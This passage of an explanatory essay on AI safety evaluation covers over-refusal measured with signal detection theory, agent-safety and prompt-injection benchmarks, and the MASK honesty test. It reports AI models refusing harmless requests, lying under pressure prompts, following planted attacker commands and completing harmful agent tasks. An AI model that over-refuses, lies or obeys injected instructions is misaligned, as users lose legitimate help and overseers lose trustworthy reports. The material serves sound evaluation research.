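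Even 26 models leave considerable uncertainty. If the models were independent and safety had no relation to capability, chance would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.39 in one sample out of twenty. That is almost exactly the 40% line, so most of the jailbreak results for chat models are hard to distinguish from zero. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for ETHICS and roughly −0.75 to −0.1 for MACHIAVELLI. The true ranges are probably wider, because models from one developer aren't independent.

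### Slope and correlation

A correlation also doesn't measure how much the safety score changes. Suppose two safety tests rank a set of models in the same order as their capability. On the first test, the score rises from 50% for the weakest model to 90% for the strongest. On the second, it rises from 88% to 90%. Both tests have a rank correlation of 1 with capability, but a developer who simply builds a more capable model can advertise a large safety gain only on the first.

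The slope captures this difference. It is the average change in the safety score for each extra point of general capability. For an ordinary correlation $r$, the two are related by

$$\text{slope} = r \times \frac{s_{\text{safety}}}{s_{\text{capability}}},$$

where each $s$ is a standard deviation across models. A rank correlation can't be converted so neatly, because it ignores the distances between scores.

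The 2024 paper mentions slope in a diagram, which marks tests with a high correlation and a high slope as open to safetywashing. A reader asked what slope added, since it tells anyone who already knows the correlation only how spread out the scores are. The reader suggested reporting either the correlation and the variance of the safety scores, or just the slope. One author largely agreed, and argued that if scores differ little between weak and strong models, a method aimed at safety will usually stand out, because greater capability alone can't produce a gain large enough to hide it. In the example, a training method that raised the score by 5 points would be obvious on the test where capability accounts for only 2 points, but a slightly larger model might gain as much on the test where capability accounts for 40.

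Scores can be close together for reasons unrelated to a test's quality. If almost every model gets nearly full marks, small chance differences determine the ranking, and the correlation and slope are not very informative. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks for this reason, because the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the possible range. Researchers should plot safety scores against capability before computing anything, and publish the spread of the scores with the correlation.

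### Why a low correlation does not make a test good

How far a noisy test lowers the correlation with capability depends on its reliability. If the capability score has no error, the approximate relation is

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}},$$

where reliability is the share of the variation between models that is not random error. With a true correlation of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A test that closely follows capability could therefore come down to the line that Ren and colleagues use for "low" simply because it is noisy.

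Researchers can check for this problem by running the test again on the same models with different items. If the models' ranking changes a great deal, researchers can learn almost nothing from the low correlation with capability. They can also compare the test with others meant to measure the same property. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of refusal, bias and recognising unsafe content often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with others carrying the same label. They don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" covers several things. But a developer who picks one of them for its low correlation with capability still needs evidence of which of those things it measures.

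## Separating recognition of harm from refusal to take part

Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose every request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful requests give more on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap because some harmless requests sound alarming and some harmful ones sound innocent. The model refuses whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

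Sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A model with a negative $c$ refuses on weak evidence, and one with a positive $c$ refuses only on strong evidence. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ is the share of harmless ones, then

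$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big].$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $z(0.1)$ is −1.28. The formulas assume that the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.

Suppose one model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, while another refuses 70% and 10%. For the first model,

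$$d' = 1.28 - (-0.52) \approx 1.81, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.28 - 0.52) \approx -0.38.$$

For the second,

$$d' = 0.52 - (-1.28) \approx 1.81, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.52 - 1.28) \approx +0.38.$$

The two models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones equally well. The first looks 20 points safer on a test of harmful requests only because it refuses more readily, and it also turns away three times as many harmless users. Raising its refusal threshold by 0.76 would make it behave exactly like the second model.

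A refusal rate can't separate sensitivity from criterion when all the test requests are harmful. A score of 90% is compatible with very different models:

| Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |
| 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| 90% | 1% | 3.61 | +0.52 |

The model in the top row can't distinguish the two kinds of request at all. The same problem arises when a developer reports that a new version refuses more harmful requests than the old one, since a lower threshold for refusal would have that effect even if the model were no better at recognizing harm.

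If a model refuses all or none of the requests in a group, $z$ is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before calculating the refusal rate. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), which tests whether models can predict their own refusals, uses this correction. The meaning of the criterion's sign depends on which response counts as a detection. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a detection is a decision to act, so a positive $c$ means that a model is cautious about acting. In a refusal test, a detection is a refusal, so a positive $c$ means that the model is reluctant to refuse.

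### Over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, a tester needs harmless requests that a careless model might mistake for harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of these, all written by hand, including questions about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) and where to buy a can of coke. It also has 200 harmful counterparts that change the harmless questions as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". OR-Bench is a later test of over-refusal. A model that never refuses gets a perfect score on the harmless questions in such a test, so that score is useful only alongside the model's score on harmful requests.

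Röttger and colleagues labelled the responses by hand. The table shows the rates of full refusal they found, with $d'$ and $c$ calculated from those rates using the correction above. The models date from 2023, so the figures illustrate the method but are weak evidence about current systems. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
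|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, with system prompt | 99.5% | 38.0% | 2.7 | −1.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, without | 97.5% | 14.0% | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Mistral 7B, with safety prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.4 | +0.1 |
| Mistral 7B, without | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.6 | +1.5 |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 6.4% | 3.4 | −0.2 |

Llama 2's system prompt raised refusals of harmful requests by 2 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 24. Nearly all of that change reflects a lower threshold for refusing, not better recognition of harm. GPT-4 refused as many harmful requests as Llama 2 did without its system prompt, but fewer than half as many harmless ones.

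Llama 2 with its prompt partly refused another 21.6% of the harmless questions. Counting these partial refusals as refusals lowers its criterion from −1.1 to about −1.5 and leaves $d'$ near 2.6.

Over-refusal can come from poor recognition of harm or from a low threshold for refusing. Röttger and colleagues mainly blame poor recognition. They argue that models react to words such as "kill" without working out the sentence's meaning, perhaps because those words appeared mostly in harmful examples during safety training. But some of their examples suggest a low threshold. Llama 2 with its system prompt fully refused 24 of 25 questions set in safe contexts such as video games, even though its replies mostly showed that it had recognised the context. Asked about killing time at an airport, it objected to the literal meaning but then gave sensible suggestions for passing the time, so it had understood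 the question.

Wang and colleagues later ran XSTest on models released in 2024 and 2025. Every model refused between 83% and 100% of the harmful requests, so those requests hardly distinguished the models. Refusal rates varied much more on the harmless requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of them, o3-mini refused 30%, and no other model refused more than 15%.

### Why sensitivity measured from refusals is not pure recognition

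Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested how far instructions can change response bias, measured by the criterion, and discriminability, measured by $d'$. They gave 13 models the same requests under 24 system prompts, which combined eight aims, such as refusing or asking for clarification, with three levels of detail. The average criterion was 0.55 when the prompt emphasised answering and 0.30 when it emphasised refusing, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. More detailed prompts lowered the criterion from 0.51 to 0.36, while $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The prompt's aim affected $d'$ a little, with averages from 2.25 to 2.46, but the differences between models were far larger.

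The results are weakest for the three most capable models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost. The analysis also counted every response other than a refusal as a failure to refuse, so a model that responded to a harmful request by asking what the user had in mind was scored the same as one that helped. About a third of all responses in the study asked for clarification.

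Gupta and Tanwisuth's $d'$ measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They warn that it does not directly measure whether the model recognises harm. A model can recognise harm without refusing. Suppose a model correctly identifies 93% of harmful requests and wrongly suspects 7% of harmless ones. Its recognition has a $d'$ of 2.95 and a criterion of 0. If it refuses only half of the requests it considers harmful, chosen at random, it refuses 46.5% of harmful requests and 3.5% of harmless ones. Calculated from those refusals, $d'$ is 1.72 and the criterion is +0.95. Someone who saw only the refusals would conclude that the model is much worse at recognising harm than it is.

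Something like this may have happened with Mistral 7B in XSTest. The safety prompt raised its $d'$ from 1.6 to 2.4 without changing the model or its knowledge. The prompt may have made the model examine each request more carefully. Or the model may have already recognised many of the harmful requests but not been trying to refuse them, since its developer described the version without the prompt as intentionally unmoderated. Refusal rates can't distinguish between these explanations, so a researcher has to measure recognition separately, either by asking the model whether each request is harmful or by examining its internals.

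### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (July 2025) took the second approach with three small open-weight models: Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. A language model processes text in tokens, and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The researchers compared hidden states at two points, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole input. The whole input ends with a few fixed tokens that the chat format adds after the request to mark the start of the model's turn.

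For ordinary requests, harmfulness and refusal go together, so a difference between refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones could reflect either. The researchers averaged the hidden states of each of these two groups and then looked at the requests where the model had made a mistake. If the hidden states reflect harmfulness, a harmful request that the model accepted should resemble the refused harmful ones. If they reflect refusal, it should resemble the accepted harmless ones. The score for a hidden state $h$ was

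$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is a group average and the cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

At the end of the user's request, harmful requests that the model accepted mostly grouped with other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused mostly grouped with other harmless ones. At the end of the whole input, requests instead grouped by whether the model would refuse them. This fits the idea that some over-refusal happens after the model has correctly represented a request as harmless. The model also represented some of the harmful requests it accepted as harmful, but it represented a few disguised ones as harmless, so it can accept a harmful request with or without recognizing the harm.

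Similar hidden states don't prove that a model uses the information in them. To test for a causal effect, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones at the first position to get a "harmfulness direction", and calculated a "refusal direction" in a similar way at the second position. Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusal rates of up to 94% and the refusal direction up to 100%, though the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Since both directions led to refusals, this part of the experiment could not show that they do different things.

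The researchers therefore changed the task so that the two directions should produce different answers. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the correct answer is "No", which is also the kind of word that begins a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction made the models switch to "Certainly", as if they now judged the request harmful. Adding the refusal direction mostly pushed the models towards saying no, so their answer generally stayed at "No".

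Part of the difference in the answers could come from where the researchers added the two directions. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to the whole input, including the question. They also had to word the question differently for different models, because small models sometimes responded to the original request instead.

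A detector based on the harmfulness signal also worked poorly on unfamiliar material. On one set of sexual content, the version built from Qwen2 caught 21.5% of the unsafe examples, and 94.1% after the researchers added 50 examples of that kind to its reference set. The harmfulness directions varied more across kinds of harm than the refusal directions did. A model may therefore have several partly separate signals for different harms rather than one general signal that works for all of them. The researchers describe their result as an "existence proof" and could not say whether it holds for models larger than 8 billion parameters.

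### Judging an agent and acting as one

The gap between recognition and refusal may matter more for agents. Wang and colleagues examined whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They ran up to 22 models, released by nine developers in 2024 or 2025, through tests that put the model in different roles.

R-Judge measures recognition of harm by having the model read a record of an agent's actions and judge whether they were unsafe. In InjecAgent and AgentHarm, the model is the agent. InjecAgent tests whether it follows commands an attacker has planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task it completes. A fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, had results for only five models, too few to support any conclusion.

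R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. Its recall is 1, because it misses no unsafe record. Its precision equals $p$, the share of records that really are unsafe. Putting these into the formula gives

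$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

R-Judge has 301 unsafe records out of 571, so $p$ is 0.527 and the program scores $1.054/1.527 = 0.690$. That beats five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, although all five could distinguish unsafe records from harmless ones to some extent. In signal detection terms, the program has a $d'$ of zero and the lowest possible criterion. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes the same problem in assessing damaged buildings, where a model can raise its F1 by calling more buildings unsafe without getting better at identifying which ones are.

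F1 is a poor measure of recognition, as two real models with nearly the same score show. Llama 3.1 8B correctly labelled only 4% of the harmless records safe, and its other published scores imply that it labelled nearly every record unsafe, for an F1 of about 0.70. OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 of 0.702, but it labelled 97% of the harmless records safe and caught roughly 55% of the unsafe ones, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 2.

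Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging recall with specificity, the share of harmless records that the model clears. The program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.5, the same as guessing. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy had a rank correlation of +0.71 with MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and +0.49 with GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The figures for specificity were only +0.16 and +0.07. When the researchers left out one developer's models at a time, the correlation with MMLU stayed between +0.66 and +0.82 for balanced accuracy and between +0.04 and +0.32 for specificity.

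Recall alone correlated with MMLU at only +0.40, so balanced accuracy follows knowledge more closely than either of its parts. Signal detection theory suggests that this is because models differ widely in their thresholds for objecting, for reasons that need not involve knowledge. A lower threshold raises recall and reduces specificity, so averaging the two cancels much of the difference between models and leaves a measure closer to sensitivity, the ability to tell unsafe records from harmless ones. On this reading, more knowledgeable models have greater sensitivity but aren't consistently more or less ready to object. This is the expected pattern if recognition is a prerequisite capability and readiness to object is a propensity.

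### Do good judges behave well?

Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and their rankings differed across the three benchmarks. The table shows five of the models, and higher numbers mean better recognition or safer behaviour.

| Model | R-Judge balanced accuracy | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
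| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Mistral Large was fairly good at judging other agents, but on average it met 76% of the grading criteria for the harmful tasks. Llama 3.1 8B barely beat guessing as a judge and had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models, though AgentHarm gives a failed attempt at a harmful task the same credit as a refusal. Llama's InjecAgent score is also uncertain because only 116 of its 300 responses were valid. Its robustness could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, depending on how one counts the other 184.

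Across the 18 models, AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.09 with R-Judge balanced accuracy and +0.02 with R-Judge specificity. Among the researchers' first seven models, the correlation with specificity had been −0.64, which suggested that models good at clearing innocent agents were worse at avoiding harm themselves. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even the result for all 18 ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when they removed one developer at a time, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the true correlation is zero.

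Safety on AgentHarm did correlate with safety on another test of conduct, in which the researchers gave the models 50 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, worded to get around refusals. After adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores, the partial correlation was +0.72 across 19 models. R-Judge balanced accuracy correlated with safety on the StrongREJECT test at −0.20, and R-Judge specificity at −0.11.

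The +0.72 correlation has a wide 95% interval, from +0.17 to +0.97, when whole developers are resampled. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and trying every possible pair of scores for them gave correlations between +0.46 and +0.78. But if both had been very safe, the interval would have run from −0.22 to +0.90. Wang and colleagues point out that both tests measure willingness to comply with harmful requests, so agreement between them doesn't show that either one measures safety in general. The agreement probably didn't come from models that refuse everything, since AgentHarm safety had almost no correlation (−0.01) with over-refusal on XSTest, although that check covered only 17 models.

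The study had little power to detect weaker relations. With 18 models, it had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. The interval for the correlation between R-Judge specificity and the StrongREJECT test ran from −0.73 to +0.56, so the two could still be substantially related in either direction.

The researchers call all their analyses exploratory because they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. They ran each model once per benchmark, and their measure of ability covers academic knowledge but not planning or tool use. They also caution that disagreement between the benchmarks doesn't make any of them invalid, because judging a record and carrying out a task are different activities. Their narrower conclusion, that a developer can't substitute one of these scores for another, is better supported because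 it depends only on the differences in ranking they observed.

### What recognition guarantees

How well a model recognizes harm limits how selectively it can refuse. A model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones refuses both at the same rate. With a $d'$ of 1, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests must also refuse about 61% of harmless ones. With a $d'$ of 3, it has to refuse only about 4%. Better recognition therefore lets a developer prevent the same amount of harm while turning away far fewer innocent users.

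Recognising harm doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse to take part, and the threshold for refusing could be anywhere. The agents in *SEAM* answered "stop" to most of the harms they had gone on to commit. A single clear exception disproves a guarantee, so these cases count against it however uncertain the correlations are. Better recognition may still make good conduct more likely on average, but 18 models are too few to tell.

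Good conduct is only partial evidence that a model recognizes harm. If a model refuses harmful requests and answers closely similar harmless ones, it must be using some difference between them, but that difference could be a single word.

A model's recall and specificity on a test like R-Judge are directly relevant if a developer will use it to review records of other agents' actions and flag the dangerous ones. But those scores don't measure what the model will do when its own task turns out to be harmful, so a developer who will use it to book travel, send emails or run code has to test it while it carries out tasks.

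## Separating knowledge from honesty and from calibration

Tests of truthfulness, like tests of refusal, mix ability and tendency. Suppose a user describes a mushroom and asks a model whether it is safe to eat. The model may say yes because it has mistaken a poisonous species for an edible one. Or it may recognise the poisonous species and say yes anyway, because it has been instructed to promote a company's foraging tours. The user gets the same false answer in both cases, but teaching the model more about mushrooms would fix only the first.

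Accuracy is the match between what a model believes and how the world is. Honesty is the match between what it says and what it believes. Calibration is the match between how confident it is and how often it is right, so that of all the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. If $T$ is the truth, $B$ the model's belief, $S$ its statement and $c$ its confidence, then

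$$\text{accurate: } B = T, \qquad \text{honest: } S = B, \qquad \text{calibrated: } P(\text{correct} \mid c) = c.$$

A model can have knowledge, honesty or calibration without the other two. If it believes something false and asserts the opposite to mislead, it has lied even though its statement is true. Accuracy depends mainly on ability, while honesty is a tendency. Calibration involves both, because a model has to judge how reliable its answers are and then report that judgment.

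### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests accuracy, though it has been treated as a test of honesty. Its 817 questions invite people, and models trained on their writing, to repeat popular misconceptions. Among early models, the larger ones did worse because they repeated the misconceptions more often. According to the MASK paper (Ren et al.), this trend reversed in still larger models, so extrapolating from the early results would have predicted the wrong direction. A plausible explanation is that learning where people are wrong takes more ability than learning what they commonly say.

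By 2024, TruthfulQA scores closely followed general capability, even among base models, which could have just repeated whatever was in their training text. *Safetywashing* also found that a given gain in capability came with about a quarter larger gain on TruthfulQA among chat models than among base models.

TruthfulQA compares a model's answers with the truth, not with what the model believes, so it scores a mistake and a lie the same way. It also puts the model under little pressure to lie. A model could get full marks and still deceive customers whenever a company told it to. Developers have sometimes overlooked the difference between accuracy and honesty. The MASK paper criticises Anthropic's 2023 Claude 2 model card for describing honesty evaluations as testing whether models were "providing accurate and factual information".

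### How MASK separates belief from statement

MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, measures a model's beliefs and its statements separately. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from about 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. They kept the other 500 private to detect models that had become too closely fitted to the public ones. A typical example works like this:

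1. The researchers choose a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)
2. They give the model a pressure prompt, written by a person, that makes a false answer attractive. It might cast the model as a speechwriter for an official who wants to claim that poverty has almost disappeared.
3. In a separate conversation, they ask the model about the proposition neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions they also ask two related questions.
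4. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the proposition. If the answers agree, they take them as its belief.
5. Another language model, acting as a judge, works out which answer to the proposition each response supports. A vague reply such as "some people say" supports none.
6. A program compares the pressured statement with the belief to score honesty, and the belief with the truth to score accuracy.

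A model lies on an example if it has a belief and contradicts it under pressure. It can also state its belief or evade the question. The honesty score is $1 - P(\text{lie})$, the share of examples on which the model does not lie.

In about a quarter of the examples, the prompt contains the relevant fact and encourages the model to tell the user something else. The researchers skip the neutral questions for these examples and assume the model knows what it has just read. Other examples ask a model to continue a draft that contains a falsehood, make up statistics, write disinformation, or defend a false claim it has already made.

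People disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but MASK requires only that a model give stable answers when nothing pushes it to lie. A model that told the same lie in the neutral conversation and under pressure would therefore count as honest. The researchers wrote scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly deceive someone, instead of checking each response for intent to mislead. They left out obvious fiction, and also prompts that claimed new evidence, because that evidence might have changed the model's belief.

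The automated scoring is reasonably reliable but far from perfect. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with it on 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the pressured scenario, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched the test's verdict of honest or dishonest in 83.6% of cases.

The researchers tested 30 models from 2023 to early 2025. Grok 2 lied most often, on 63.0% of the examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% and was openly honest on 47.6%, the highest rate of any model. A single run understates how easily models lie. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of examples in one run, but over ten runs it lied at least once on 63.0%.

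Across 27 of the models, the rank correlation with training compute was +87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for the honesty score. In a post about the paper, Ren and colleagues claim only that more capable models "do not necessarily become more honest", which is a safer interpretation than saying that scale makes models lie.

They also showed that honesty can change without new knowledge. A short instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score of the smallest Llama 2 model by 12.2% and that of the next larger one by 8.8%. Training that pushed the models' internal representations towards honesty raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%. Both results are consistent with classifying honesty as a propensity, although neither method came close to eliminating lies.

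### How ignorance can raise an honesty score

MASK doesn't fully remove the influence of ability, because a model without a consistent belief can't be caught lying. The overall lie rate is a product:

$$P(\text{lie}) = P(\text{belief}) \times P(\text{lie} \mid \text{belief}).$$

Suppose model A has consistent beliefs on 50% of the examples and lies on 50% of those, while model B has consistent beliefs on 90% and lies on 40% of those.

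| | Has a belief | Lies, given a belief | Lies overall | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Model B | 90% | 40% | 36% | 64% |

Model A has the better honesty score, but only because it knows less. When both models know the answer, A lies more often.

Missing beliefs also lower the accuracy score, while protecting the honesty score. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* (2026) explains that the standard scoring counts a missing belief as incorrect for accuracy and as not a lie for honesty. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so part of the contrast between +87.3% and −59.9% comes from this scoring rule.

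Ren and colleagues anticipated this objection and recalculated the honesty score without the examples on which a model had no belief. The correlation with compute was still negative but weaker, and it disappeared when they counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten runs. Their results therefore still support the claim that scale fails to make models honest, but they are much weaker evidence that larger models are less honest.

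The paper shows the corrected results in a chart, but its table of individual models keeps the original denominator. The last column below is a rough check calculated from that table's published rates. It divides lies by the total of lies and openly honest answers.

| Model | Openly honest | Lied | Neither | Accuracy | Lies among clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% | 49% |
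| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 23.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.1% | 43.5% | 29.4% | 73.8% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% | 67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% | 36% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest lie rate of all the models tested. Its official honesty score was 86.9%, well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4%. Counting only clear answers, however, it lied about half the time, more often than Claude did. But the much larger Llama 3.1 70B lied more than three times as often as Llama 3.2 1B overall, and it still lied more often among clear answers, though the gap was much smaller.

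This calculation is also flawed, because "neither" includes evasions as well as missing beliefs. A model that evaded 98 questions and lied on two would have a lie rate of 100% among clear answers. It would be fairer to drop only the missing beliefs, as the paper's appendix does. Even then, each model's score would come from a different set of examples, and the more knowledgeable models would face additional questions on obscure facts. A researcher could avoid this by comparing models only on propositions about which all of them have consistent beliefs. The examples that state the fact in the prompt also help, since a model needs only to read the prompt to know the answer.

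The denominator matters even more when a developer turns the score into a limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, describes xAI's ceiling of 50% on the dishonesty rate. A model that gave clear answers on fewer than half of the examples would pass even if all those answers were lies. Models can still exceed the ceiling. According to the post, xAI reported a rate of 71.9% for its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 and released it anyway, arguing partly that few people would use it as a general assistant.

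### MASK scores since the original study

Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard reports results on the 500 private examples. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning has an honesty score of 95.3%, compared with 55.9% for an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42.6% for Mistral Medium 3. All three were on the leaderboard by September 2025, so the scores are for models at least a year old.

Ignorance can't explain most of these differences. Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the honesty score, but puts the combined share of evasions and missing beliefs at roughly 25% to 35% for all models. That 10-point range is too small to explain the gap of more than 50 points between Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral Medium 3. The confound is therefore much more serious when comparing very small models with very large ones than when comparing leading models with each other.

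The leaderboard also lists some models at more than one level of reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3% without extended reasoning and 82.1% with it. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 49.7%, 48.9% and 46.8% at low, medium and high reasoning effort, differences within the margin of error. More reasoning usually makes a model more capable, but here it came with greater honesty in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and no clear change in o3-mini.

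The best public evidence from 2026 comes from xAI, though its figures are hard to compare over time. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports dishonesty rates of 43% for Grok 4 and 27% for Grok 4.20 on a modified version of MASK. xAI had trained Grok 4.20 against harmful tendencies, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) had already reported that training a model to be honest reduced deception. But the 2026 card suggests the gain in honesty may come from better instruction-following, which is an ability.

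It is unclear why following instructions better would make a model more honest under pressure, since the pressure often comes from the instructions. In the same card, xAI reports that Grok 4.20 follows system prompts better and has become more vulnerable to ones that encourage misuse. With such a prompt, its violation rate was 32%, up from 16% for Grok 4. If xAI is right about both results, the same ability made the model safer on one test and less safe on the other.

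xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, from July 2026, gives a dishonesty rate of only 0.67%. Grok 4.5 may be more honest than Grok 4.20, but the fall from 27% isn't a measure of the improvement, because xAI had also changed the test. The new version, MASK-Rectified, doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. On that version, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.90% for the next model, nearly three times the rate for Grok 4.5, though still low.

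A good argument for the new rule is that lying involves intending the listener to believe the statement, and an actor who delivers a false line has no such intention. But it is hard to decide which roles are obvious, and to whom. A model playing a press officer may be following a script when it writes a false press release, but the release could still deceive its readers. Ren and colleagues had tried to exclude obvious role-play when they wrote the scenarios, so xAI's rule may remove some cases they meant to count as lies. Publishing the same model's scores with and without the rule would show how much it matters.

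*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one person's project, adds seven newer model runs and reports that accuracy kept rising with compute. Most of the new models were about as honest as the old trend predicted, or less so. Two were far more honest than predicted and were also among the most accurate. The preview gives no scores and doesn't name the two models, and the compute figures for closed models are estimates. If the finding holds up, though, highly capable models can do well or badly on MASK, as one would expect if it measures a propensity.

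### Calibration and the Brier score

A model can be honest about its beliefs and still mislead people about how likely those beliefs are to be true. The usual measure of confidence, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if right and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if wrong.

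The trouble with comparing models on this score is that it combines calibration with accuracy. Take all the answers that a model gives with confidence $c$, and suppose a share $p$ of them are right. Their average score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = \underbrace{(p-c)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The calibration term is zero when the stated confidence equals $p$, the share of correct answers. The refinement term doesn't depend on the stated confidence. It is largest when half of the answers are right and shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1.

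Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while a second is right 95% of the time and always reports 85% confidence.

| | Right | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Second model | 95% | 85% | 0.01 | 0.0475 | 0.0575 |

The second model is worse calibrated than the first, but its Brier score, where lower is better, is about three quarters lower. A developer that replaced the first model with the second could wrongly report the lower score as an improvement in calibration.

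The same thing happens with real models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues compared both measures with accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, after orienting them so that higher meant better calibration. Among chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score but only 20.1% for root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average calibration term. The difference was larger among base models, at 98.6% and 2.5%, and the paper reports a similar one among image classifiers.

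They also found that RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. The training that turns a base model into a chat model apparently made calibration worse, so calibration can deteriorate even when a developer is trying to make a model more useful.

Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error for comparisons between models. They accept that the Brier score can work for comparing calibration methods on a single model, whose accuracy is roughly fixed. But RMS calibration error doesn't measure how well a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two models are each right 75% of the time. One assigns 75% confidence to every answer. The other might assign 100% to half of its answers and be right on all of them, and assign 50% to the rest and be right on half. Both have a calibration error of zero, but only the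 second helps a user decide which answers to check. The second also has a better Brier score, 0.125 compared with 0.1875 (lower is better). Researchers who want to know whether a model's confidence is useful should therefore report accuracy, calibration error and the Brier score together.

### Guessing when unsure

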